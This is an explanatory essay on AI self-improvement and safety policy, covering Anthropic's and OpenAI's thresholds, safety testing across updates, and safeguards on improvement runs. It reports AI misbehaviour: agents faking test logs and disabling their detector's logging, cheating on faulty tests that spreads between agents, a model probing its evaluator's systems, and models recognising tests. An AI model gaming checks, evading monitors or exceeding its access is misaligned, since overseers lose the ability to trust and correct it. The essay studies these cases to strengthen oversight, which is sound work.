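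A developer could make the rule firmer by deciding how much uncertainty it will accept. Suppose an estimate of the acceleration factor has a standard error of 0.3. If the company waits until its best estimate reaches 2, the true figure is as likely to be above 2 as below it. If it acts as soon as there is a 10% chance that the true figure exceeds 2, it acts at an estimate of about 1.6 (2 − 1.28 × 0.3), but nine times out of ten the true figure will not yet have reached 2. Acting early that often would be unreasonable for a long halt to development, but reasonable for starting security work that takes months.

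Anthropic suggests in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. One could be based on the share of research that Claude "leads". Anthropic already estimates this share, which it put at 26% in September, and the estimate doesn't require working out how fast progress would have been without AI. The threshold would need a stable definition of "leads" and an outside check of the count, since a company could otherwise stay below it by relabelling the work.

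### Clauses about rivals

Under its earlier policy, Anthropic committed to keeping its own risks at acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It dropped that approach in version 3 because it worried that a pause by careful companies alone would let the least careful ones set the pace of development. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's current policy commits it to delay development or deployment in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a model past the automated research threshold, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong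 safety argument. Anthropic must then delay until it matches or exceeds their level of protection.

These commitments don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is probably the most dangerous case. Both also require clear or strong evidence about other companies, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information, so when it is uncertain, the commitments allow it to go ahead. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

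OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. That last condition still lets the least careful company set the minimum standard. If several developers adopt the same clause, each can cite the others' adjustments to justify its own.

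The case for such clauses is stronger for some harms than for others. If a rival's model already gives a would-be poisoner all the help they could use, a second model with the same abilities adds little danger. With self-improvement, each company adds its own risk. Suppose each of two companies has an independent 1% chance of losing control of the systems it uses to build their successors. The chance that at least one loses control is 1.99%, so the second company almost doubles the risk and can't excuse its own unsafe research by pointing to the first. It can still argue that its presence makes the other company safer, for example by producing safety research that both use, but it needs separate evidence of that benefit.

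Anthropic limits this kind of reasoning. If it judges the industry's overall risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must say so and describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors'. When such an argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must approve the risk report along with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

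Commercial interest makes these checks important. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. A company in that position has a strong reason to conclude that its competitors are close behind, and that conclusion releases it from the first commitment to delay.

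### Thresholds that change as models approach them

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In October 2024, the company turned this threshold into a checkpoint, which called for more testing and faster preparation but no longer automatically required stronger safeguards. It had concluded that such abilities did not need stronger safeguards at the levels it first considered.

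The same update introduced the threshold for AI research. A model would cross it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically accelerate the growth in effective scale. In March 2025 the company split these into two levels. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, clarified the research threshold in April, and revised it again in July. The lower level no longer exists, and the criterion for replacing researchers now refers to the entire research staff.

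This change most deserves the criticism. A model could replace a junior researcher long before it could replace everyone, so the old level provided an early warning that the present text lacks. Anthropic comes close to admitting this gap in its remark about adding earlier thresholds.

Anthropic has also changed its safeguards. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing the first model that needed its third level of protection, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that this level's security had to withstand. Anthropic argued that misuse by large numbers of people was more likely to come through a trick that bypassed the safeguards than through stolen weights, and that the danger from automated research at that stage was sabotage by the AI itself. These arguments are reasonable, but Anthropic had a conflict of interest in judging them because it was about to release a model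 that had to meet the requirement.

A company may revise a threshold for reasons other than convenience. Anthropic presented the April clarification as a response to readers who had found the wording unclear. The July revision addresses a real problem, since a steady pace of progress is weak evidence of a runaway process. But it took effect on 8 July, and the next risk report assessed the company's position as of 15 July. Outsiders can't tell whether that assessment would have reached a different conclusion under the earlier wording.

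Anthropic could remove that doubt with little effort. Whenever it changes a threshold, it could assess its models once under both the old and new wording and publish both results. Readers could then see whether the revision changed the result and, if so, how.

Anthropic's declaration in November that it had met the threshold counts in its favour. The definition is flexible enough that the company could probably have kept saying it had not, and it was preparing to sell shares at the time. But it made the declaration in a document where misleading investors has legal consequences, so its candour there doesn't show how it would behave if only the voluntary policy required it to disclose this.

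### From commitments to public goals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. Since February 2026, most of the specific safeguards have appeared in a Frontier Safety Roadmap as public goals that are "not hard commitments". Anthropic promises to grade its own progress and to try not to weaken goals merely because it can't reach them.

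*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, predicts that it will upset people who saw the old policy as binding on Anthropic. The post argues that the company could always revise the policy, and had warned from the start that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. In its view, the new version describes more honestly how binding the old one was.

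A company that writes its own rules can rewrite them, but a firm promise makes that harder. A company that breaks or withdraws one has to explain itself to its staff and the public, and the embarrassment is part of what makes the promise work. Missing an ambitious goal is much less embarrassing, because everyone expects some ambitious goals to fail.

One advantage of public goals is that a company can set them for work that nobody yet knows how to finish. By April 2026 Anthropic had launched its planned security research projects and completed an internal report on data retention. It then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for running them. If a rule had required guaranteed results, Anthropic might have chosen projects that were more certain to succeed but less useful. But launching research is much easier than securing a model against a powerful state, which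 the threshold plan requires.

A threshold is most useful when a company has decided how to respond to it before coming under pressure. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met this threshold. It had a list of projects to continue and reports to write, but no rule requiring it to complete them before starting the next training run.

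## Testing whether safety survives each update

Company thresholds are based on what a model can do. An update can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests without pushing it past any of these thresholds, and only a new test of its refusals would reveal the change. A passing result applies only to the version tested, and the version in use may be many updates newer.

### From one version to a whole lineage

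Gong and colleagues distinguish four things an assessor can evaluate: a state (the whole system at one moment, including its memory and tools), a single update, a trajectory (the series of states one system passes through), and a whole lineage (including successor models trained on the system's output).

| What is evaluated | Question about a coding agent with a permission rule | What the answer can miss |
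|---|---|---|
| State | How often does this version break the rule? | Anything that changes afterwards |
| Update | Did the rate rise after the latest change? | A rise too small to detect in one step |
| Trajectory | How has the rate moved since the first version, and did a repaired fault return? | Copies and successors outside the series |
| Lineage | Which skills, copies and successors picked up the fault? | Descendants that nobody recorded |

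To evaluate an update, an assessor subtracts the old version's failure rate from the new one's. The assessor has to give both versions the same tasks and score them with the same judge. A stricter judge would make an unchanged system look worse, and a judge trained on the system's own output might become lenient. If the judge has to change, the assessor can rescore saved versions with the new judge to see how much of the difference comes from that change.

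The result also depends on which earlier version the assessor compares with. The rule-breaking of the agent described earlier rises too slowly for a 300-task test to detect from one update to the next. Compared with the original version, however, the rise reaches two standard errors after six updates and about five standard errors after twenty. The developer therefore has to keep the original version, or at least its full results.

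A clear rise still doesn't prove that self-improvement caused it, because the tasks or the users may have changed too. Gong and colleagues propose running two copies from the same starting point on the same tasks, with updates switched off in one.

They also suggest a way to check whether the selection step favours unsafe changes. Suppose the system proposes two changes, one that causes harm in 10% of tasks and one in 30%. Choosing between them at random would cause harm in 20% of tasks on average. If the procedure always picks the second because it scores better on the task, selection adds ten percentage points of risk. Calculating this requires keeping the rejected candidates and testing them as well.

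### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose one version completes 300 test tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.00994. The assessor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately the same limit when there are no failures. At a 1% failure rate, a system that does 10,000 tasks a day could still fail about 100 times a day.

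Suppose each update has a 1% chance of permanently destroying a safety property. The chance that the property survives 50 updates is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. After 100 updates it is about 37%. For the property to have a 95% chance of surviving 50 updates, the risk per update would have to be about 0.1%.

The two 1% figures measure different things. Testing a version 300 times limits the plausible failure rate of that version, but only a record of many updates can show how often updates destroy a property. The agent AIDE² found seven improvements to itself in eight days. Even if all seven had preserved the property, the same formula would show only that the risk per update was below about 35%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 updates without a loss. Few developers could wait for such a record, so they have to keep testing the property itself.

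Both calculations assume independent tests, so the 300 tasks should be drawn separately from the kind of work the system will do. If they are 30 situations in ten wordings each, and the wording never affects the result, the assessor effectively has only 30 tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to 9.5%.

Updates are independent if a loss of safety at one makes a loss at another neither more nor less likely. Without independence, a 1% chance of loss at each of 50 updates is compatible with anything from a 50% chance that safety survives them all (if no run would suffer more than one loss) to a 99% chance (if the same runs would suffer every loss). The chance can fall below 50% if each update makes the next more dangerous. If the risk starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per update, the chance of getting through all 50 is only 17%. Self-improvement makes this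 kind of dependence plausible because each version writes or selects the next change.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving mathematically that the change is an improvement. Practical AI systems can't produce such proofs, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing. The system starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files, and the language model inside the agent never changes.

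In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new agent takes a coding test, then joins the archive if it still runs and can edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements also helped when the researchers swapped in other language models.

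None of the conditions for joining the archive concerned safety. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary from the company that helped develop the system, describes an agent that wrote a fake log showing that its unit tests (checks on small pieces of code) had all passed, though none had run. The log then became part of the agent's input, so the agent later treated the code as tested. Zhang and colleagues trace the behaviour to the underlying model rather than to self-modification. The model tended to invent tool results when its input grew very long.

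The researchers then asked the system to eliminate faked tool use. They had the agents' code write special markers whenever an agent actually used a tool, so markers in the model's ordinary text showed that it was imitating tool use. Each agent received a score from 0 to 2, averaged over three tasks. Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 with a genuine partial solution, in a lineage that had tried measures such as deleting invented results from the output. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, but it was the agent mentioned earlier that had removed the logging its detector needed, despite an instruction to leave the markers alone.

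Judged by score alone, this agent was the best in the run. Its edit looked like routine tidying because it replaced the text markers with a neater record format. The researchers found the problem because they had recorded every change. They had also hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the code was visible. But the agent still controlled the log that the detector read, so hiding the code could not protect the detector.

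### Losing safety while gaining skill

An agent can also lose safety behaviour without cheating on any test. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looked for such losses in agents that changed their models, memories, tools or workflows. In one experiment, a coding agent drew up lessons from three rounds of ordinary software tasks. With these lessons in its memory, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and the share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

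Another experiment used 20 rounds of automatic search to find a better workflow for coding problems. The new workflow, which made three attempts at each problem and chose the best, looked harmless, but the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step favoured detailed answers, so it could choose fully working malicious code over a harmless simulation. An improvement procedure that scored only coding ability would have had no basis for rejecting either change.

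When a model trained on tasks it had generated itself, its safety score declined gradually over 200 steps, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly unsafe. By contrast, a customer-service agent with a growing memory seemed stable until its safety collapsed at round 60 of 100. In the preceding ten rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

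Tests at regular intervals would probably catch the gradual decline. In the sudden collapse, a passing result at round 50 would have been out of date almost immediately, so it would make sense to test again whenever the system stores a memory from an unusually well-rewarded episode. The timing of the collapse is uncertain, though, because the researchers used only ten test questions every ten rounds.

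Simple repairs helped but did not restore the original behaviour. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. Extra safety training after self-training raised one model's safety score only from 59.5% to 62.75%. These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and the workflow agent had refused few harmful requests even at the start. The losses may therefore differ in size in current systems, but the case for retesting safety separately from skill doesn't depend on their exact size.

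#### Measuring drift

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to measure drift with a single number they could use to stop an improvement run. Their Goal Drift Index combines changes in an answer's meaning (weighted 0.38), statistical distribution (0.29), structure (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12). They ran an 8-billion-parameter model for up to 20 improvement cycles on each of 189 tasks, stopping if the index passed 0.44.

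| Tasks | Gain in quality | Mean drift index | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 18.3% | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 16.8% | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 3.8% | 0.354 | 170 |

The last row is the most informative because average drift on the truthfulness tasks stayed well below the limit, yet the model broke the rules 170 times, including 91 fabrications and 48 overconfident answers. A small change in an answer's wording and structure can turn a true statement into a false one. The index may be useful as an alarm, but it can't replace direct tests of the behaviour that matters.

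The threshold also came from a short trial of three cycles on each of 18 tasks, although the main runs lasted up to 20 cycles. Some of the reported results are inconsistent, with the share of tasks that converged given as both 27.5% and 91.5%. The paper is therefore weak evidence that drift control works over long runs.

### Traits hidden in training data

Experiments on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, suggest that an updated system needs testing even if someone has checked all the data that went into the update. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue sequences of numbers. They keep only the correctly formatted numbers and train a "student" model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes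 answers "cat", though its training data never mentioned cats.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tracked such a trait across successive generations of models. They trained three copies of a model to prefer owls, had each copy generate 30,000 number sequences, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those that passed the filter. They repeated this for ten generations. The three teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation of students and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

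After the first generation, the share of answers mentioning owls fell by an average of only about 10% of its remaining value per generation. A test of the first step alone would have been misleading, because if every generation had lost as much as the first, only about 0.3% of answers would have mentioned owls by the tenth.

Vo and colleagues also measured activity inside the models. When they removed the standard opening instruction, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but the internal trace of the trait remained on every test question. Passing a behavioural test under one set of instructions therefore didn't show that the trait was gone.

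The owl results may not generalise far. The researchers picked the teachers for two of the three lineages because much of their output passed the filter. All three lineages used LoRA, a low-compute training method that adds a small set of adjustable numbers to a frozen model. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they retrained the whole model, and that it depended heavily on using the same instructions in training and testing. In one of their setups, a student answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time with matching instructions and 12.9% with none, compared with 8.9% before training. They regard subliminal learning as an unstable way to transmit behaviour.

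*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found, contrary to earlier work, that the teacher and student need not share starting weights, training data, size or architecture. Using a different kind of model as the successor therefore doesn't reliably block subliminal learning. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can pick up a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same one. An assessor who knows that a parent model has a fault should therefore test the successor for related faults under several different instructions.

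### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can pick up bad behaviour from one another without being retrained. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade code written specially to pass a test and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. An honest agent could therefore fail the faulty test or report it, but could not pass it.

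In Vaid's tests of GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. The rate was 94% when agents could see a shared record with a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4% when the record contained only honest work. The effect also appeared in every other OpenAI model Vaid tested, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Catching the cheat was only a partial defence. An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the record still cheated. Other agents can still learn a method that passes the test from a rejected cheat. Warnings worked better if they came early. When an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test, 20% cheated if the record had no label on the cheat, compared with 82% if the record already marked it as accepted.

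Vaid then placed a single cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The cheating did not always carry over to new problems. When agents moved to a new problem within the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, every agent followed the rule on a second problem.

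Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all of them used programming problems with a faulty test, so they don't show how often cheating would start and spread in ordinary work. They do show that safety tests on the right model can still mislead if the agent isn't shown the kind of shared record it will work with. New entries in that record can change the agent's behaviour as much as a new version of the model would, so assessors should test it with a realistic record that includes some bad examples.

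### Recognised tests and hidden reasoning

All this evidence is weaker if a model can detect when it is being tested. Gong and colleagues note that systems may behave differently when they expect evaluation or further training. The model may therefore behave less safely in use than the 300 clean results suggest. If it recognised 240 of the 300 tasks as tests and behaved well on them for that reason, only the other 60 would be informative, and the upper limit on its failure rate would rise from 1% to about 5%. In practice, the assessor would not know which 60 they were.

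Self-improvement could worsen the problem of agents recognising tests, even without any intention to deceive. If recognising tests raised an agent's score, the procedure would keep changes that helped it do so. Tests that closely resemble real tasks reduce the problem, as does checking test results against records of real use.

Assessors have partly compensated by reading the reasoning that models write out before they act. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides oversight into audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigations after incidents. Readable reasoning can help with all three. But in December 2026 the institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other methods cannot yet fully replace readable reasoning.

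This decline also makes versions harder to compare. If monitors find suspicious reasoning in 3% of one version's tasks and 1% of the next version's, the new version may be safer, or it may simply write down less of its reasoning. An assessor can check by giving both versions tasks known to reward cheating and comparing their actions as well as their written reasoning.

### Tests to keep out of the system's reach

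A self-improving system needs some tests that it can run freely, or it could not tell whether a change had helped. Others have to stay outside the improvement procedure, which should be unable to read them, edit them or decide when they run:

- a fixed set of safety tasks, with a fixed judge, for comparing every version with the first;
- tests of whether permissions still hold and people can still stop the system;
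- tasks based on past failures, to show whether a repaired fault has returned;
- new tasks that no earlier version has seen, including open-ended searches for unfamiliar faults;
- the logs on which these tests rely, recorded by the surrounding computer system so that the agent cannot change them.

The last item would have protected the detector in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment. A fixed set of tasks gives comparable results but gradually misses new kinds of failure, so the developer also needs new tasks. Running the new tasks on saved versions shows whether a fault is really new.

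Even a secret test becomes less reliable if the improvement procedure uses its result to select updates. A candidate that breaks a rule in 2% of tasks has only a 0.2% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. But if the procedure submits 50 such candidates, there is about an 11% chance that at least one will pass and be kept. The developer therefore needs one set of hidden tests for selecting updates and a second set that isn't used for selection. If the developer rejects an update because of the second set, that set has been used for selection too, and some of its tasks should be replaced.

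Keeping the test files secret is not enough if the system can reach the computers that hold them. During one of AISI's tests of hacking ability, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. AISI treats the number of cheating attempts it detects as a minimum because its monitor can miss such behaviour.

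## Safeguards on the improvement process

Tests can show that an update made a system less safe, but they can't undo the update or stop the next one. A developer that allows self-improvement also needs rules on who may start a run, what the run can use and change, and when it must end. Anthropic's published policy covers some of this, but it has no rules on protecting parts of the system from change, approving changes according to their size, or returning to an earlier version. Anthropic and other developers may have unpublished internal rules.

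### Starting a run and limiting its reach

A named person should approve each improvement run before it begins, so that someone has thought about what it could do and is accountable for it. In March 2024 an international group of scientists called for a red line against AI systems improving themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer, Duan and colleagues point out in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) that it remains unclear what makes such approval meaningful. At the least, the approver should know which version the run starts from, which parts it may change, its computing budget and who can stop it.

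Approving only the first start of an improvement process does little good. A restart after an incident also needs its own approval, preferably from someone who isn't responsible for the schedule. After OpenAI resumed its tests in July, its agents regained internet access within about a day. The company has since begun writing rules about restarts. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development decisions, but the rule has been loose in practice. A goal archived in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) allowed the officer to permit temporary internal use of a new model before its alignment audit was complete, and the company expected that the officer usually would. Anthropic retired that goal in October, so it is unclear whether the practice continues.

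Limits on computing power and access contain the damage if the approver was wrong. A limit on each run is not enough, because 200 runs that each use 0.1% of a company's computers use a fifth of them in total. Access limits fail when systems that look separate share infrastructure, as OpenAI's tests did. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes, mainly to learn how much they slow down work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

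### Protected parts and the size of a change

A self-improving system should not be able to change the hidden tests, the rule for accepting updates, the logs, its own permissions or the means of stopping it. Otherwise it could approve its own faults. This protection fails if the system can influence a protected part indirectly, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could through their logs. Engineers may also use the model to help maintain the protected parts, as Anthropic's staff did with Claude Opus 4.6. To prevent this, people or an older, well-tested model would have to do that work instead.

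Nobody can review every memory entry by hand, so the strictness of approval has to depend on the change. Some regulated industries sort changes in a similar way. A developer could use a scheme like this:

| Change | Approval | What calls for stricter review |
|---|---|---|
| A memory entry or a skill for one agent | Automatic tests | Other agents start to use it |
| Shared skills, tools or instructions | Automatic tests and one engineer | The change adds a permission |
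| Retrained weights | A review team, after full safety tests | The model will help build its successor |
| The improvement procedure or a protected part | A senior officer outside the team | Always gets the strictest review |

The top row is the weak point, because lessons saved as memory entries were enough to make Shao and colleagues' coding agent refuse far fewer harmful requests. Small changes also add up, and a gradual decline may be clear only in comparison with the original version. A developer should therefore run the full safety tests after a set number of small updates, however harmless each one looked. Checking code changes individually, as Anthropic's automated reviewer and engineers do, doesn't address this gradual decline.

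### Logs, saved versions and rollback

A complete log lets investigators work out which version of the system took an action and which later versions inherited its effects. It fails if the system can edit it, if it leaves out an activity that turns out to matter, or if nobody understands what the entries mean, as happened with OpenAI's warning signs in May.

Saved versions let a developer go back to a system it has reason to trust, if it has kept enough of them. If a slow decline takes six updates to notice, a developer that saves only the last five versions may have no clean one left. Each saved version should include memory, tools and instructions as well as weights, since restoring the old weights would not remove a harmful skill stored outside them.

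Rollback also doesn't undo effects outside the system. The withdrawn version's code may already be in other products, and its output may be in a successor's training data. The developer therefore needs a list of everything derived from each version. Without one, it may overlook something when it shuts a model down, as OpenAI did. Research systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine keep an archive of versions by design, but an archive is only useful for rollback if someone has decided when to use it.

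### Securing the weights

Theft is more serious if the stolen system can improve itself, because it could become much more dangerous than it was when it was taken. Clymer and colleagues also consider agents that copy themselves onto the internet and go on improving for months or years before they cause serious harm.

The weakest point in a developer's security may be an employee, a supplier or the model itself. Several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have security standards for their model weights, but protecting them against the best-resourced attackers takes far more than ordinary security practice. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's output came from a particular set of weights, which would help reveal whether an attacker had secretly altered or replaced the model. While building it, the company introduced digital signatures for all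 its internal model traffic, and these have so far caught one rare and harmless fault.

### Deciding when to stop

A developer should write down its stopping conditions before a run, because people who have spent weeks on it will find reasons to continue. For small systems, the conditions can be numerical. Sahoo and colleagues ended a run when quality changed by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row, drift or the risk of losing earlier gains passed a limit, a cycle satisfied none of its constraints, or the run reached the maximum number of cycles. They suggest considering a maximum of five to seven cycles, since most of the gains came early.

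The rule on constraints is an example of a stopping condition that is too weak. The truthfulness runs averaged 2.7 violations each, so a run could evidently continue after breaking a rule. A stricter condition would end the run at the first violation of any rule that matters for safety.

Companies have found it harder to stop. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), but that pause came after the damage was done. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts is a real stopping condition, and a better one, because staff have to justify continuing rather than stopping.

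### The "bare minimum" and Anthropic's plans

*Bare Minimum Mitigations* came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and government policy, and has authors at both Chinese and Western institutions. Its two thresholds are not binding, and the paper describes them as "communication tools, not triggers for action".

A developer reaches the first threshold when losing its AI agents would reduce its software research productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. Anthropic has probably reached it. Thomas Kwa of METR estimated that AI multiplied a researcher's output at Anthropic by about 2.5. Losing the AI would then cut output by 60% (1 − 1/2.5), compared with roughly 50% from losing half the staff.

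The second threshold is much higher. AI agents would have to be able to reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with help from at most a handful of people with generic technical skills. They would also have to use less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. "Catastrophic" here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Clymer and colleagues accept that AI may never cross this threshold.

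They attach two recommendations to each threshold. Anthropic (2026) has related goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and others in its scaling policy.

| Recommendation | Closest Anthropic plan | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| First threshold: understand the safety-critical details of how AI is trained, tested and assured | Central records of all critical AI development by 1 January 2027 | Having a record doesn't mean that people understand it |
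| First threshold: detect serious misuse of computing power by internal agents | Use AI to search those records for worrying behaviour by people and AI | The policy sets no compute limit for experiments |
| Second threshold: quickly tell the home government about new catastrophic risks | Publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | The policy requires publication, not a direct warning |
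| Second threshold: prevent theft by AI systems, insiders and well-resourced attackers | Make "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027 | The goal is progress on a list, not proof against such attackers |

Anthropic's logging plan, which it calls "eyes on everything", would collect its development records in one place and have AI search them for security threats, suspicious behavior by insiders, and training that conflicts with the published principles for Claude. The plan's effectiveness depends largely on what the company counts as "critical". The OpenAI incident began with an agent leaving a note about a missing file, which few people would have considered critical.

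The plan also conflicts with one part of *Bare Minimum Mitigations*, in which Clymer and colleagues say that developers should not rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. Anthropic has little choice but to use AI, since no team of people could read records of everything its agents do. But if Claude reviews Claude's work, the reviewer could share a blind spot with the agent that did the work and miss the same problem. The company could reduce this danger by having people read a random sample of the records and by planting known problems to see whether Claude finds them.

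#### Whether the safeguards will arrive in time

Clymer and colleagues warned in April 2025 that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. Anthropic wrote in its Roadmap that its AI might dramatically accelerate research as soon as early 2027, and that the company expected to have met most of its goals by then. But on 10 November 2026 it determined that it had met its threshold for automated research, when the logging goal was still more than seven weeks from its target date and the main security goal more than seven months. The determination rested on a forecast, so the safeguards may still be ready before the acceleration they are meant for, but the margin is small.

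Anthropic's record on earlier goals is mixed. It finished one on red-teaming (attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses) almost three months early. That goal required the company's own methods to find problems at least as serious as those outsiders found in its bug bounties. In 24 comparisons, an automated system beat the best human submission 23 times and tied once. It took a day or two, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

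Anthropic delayed the first phase of its isolation project from May to September to work on more urgent security improvements. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against Claude's published principles, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed. That is a sensible reason to drop a check for common problems, but a weaker one for a check meant to catch rare problems, which would find nothing most of the time even if it worked well.

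Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the whole arrangement depends on trust, because Anthropic can change the contents at any time. The Roadmap has dates and a public record of changes, so readers can see when a goal slips, but they can't make the company wait until the goal is met.

### Slowing down as a safeguard

A developer can also slow the process down if reviewers can't keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two ways to do this.

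Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety projects. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

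The second measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not use it for research to make future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment, and the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen.

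The waiting period gives reviewers a chance to finish an audit before a new model starts work on its successor. It doesn't cover testing, however, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. Anthropic also decides which models count as advancing the frontier, so a series of small improvements might never trigger the waiting period.

#### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project has a mathematical model of how AI research might speed up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses it to estimate that the six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because staff keep finding better methods with the models they already have, and the postponed training run can presumably use those methods when it starts.

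The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to each new model. The table combines Lifland's estimates with estimates for superintelligence from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). All the estimates assume the wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Wait before each new model does capabilities research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
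|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | About 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

The two sets of estimates come from versions of the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large, and he generously assumes that the longer wait applies to every incremental improvement.

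Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By Gould and Bostock's figures, each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.1 days. If that ratio held for longer waits, a one-year delay would need a wait of nearly six months. But the ratio falls from 2.6 for a 14-day wait to 2.1 for a 60-day wait, so the wait might have to be longer still. During the wait, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

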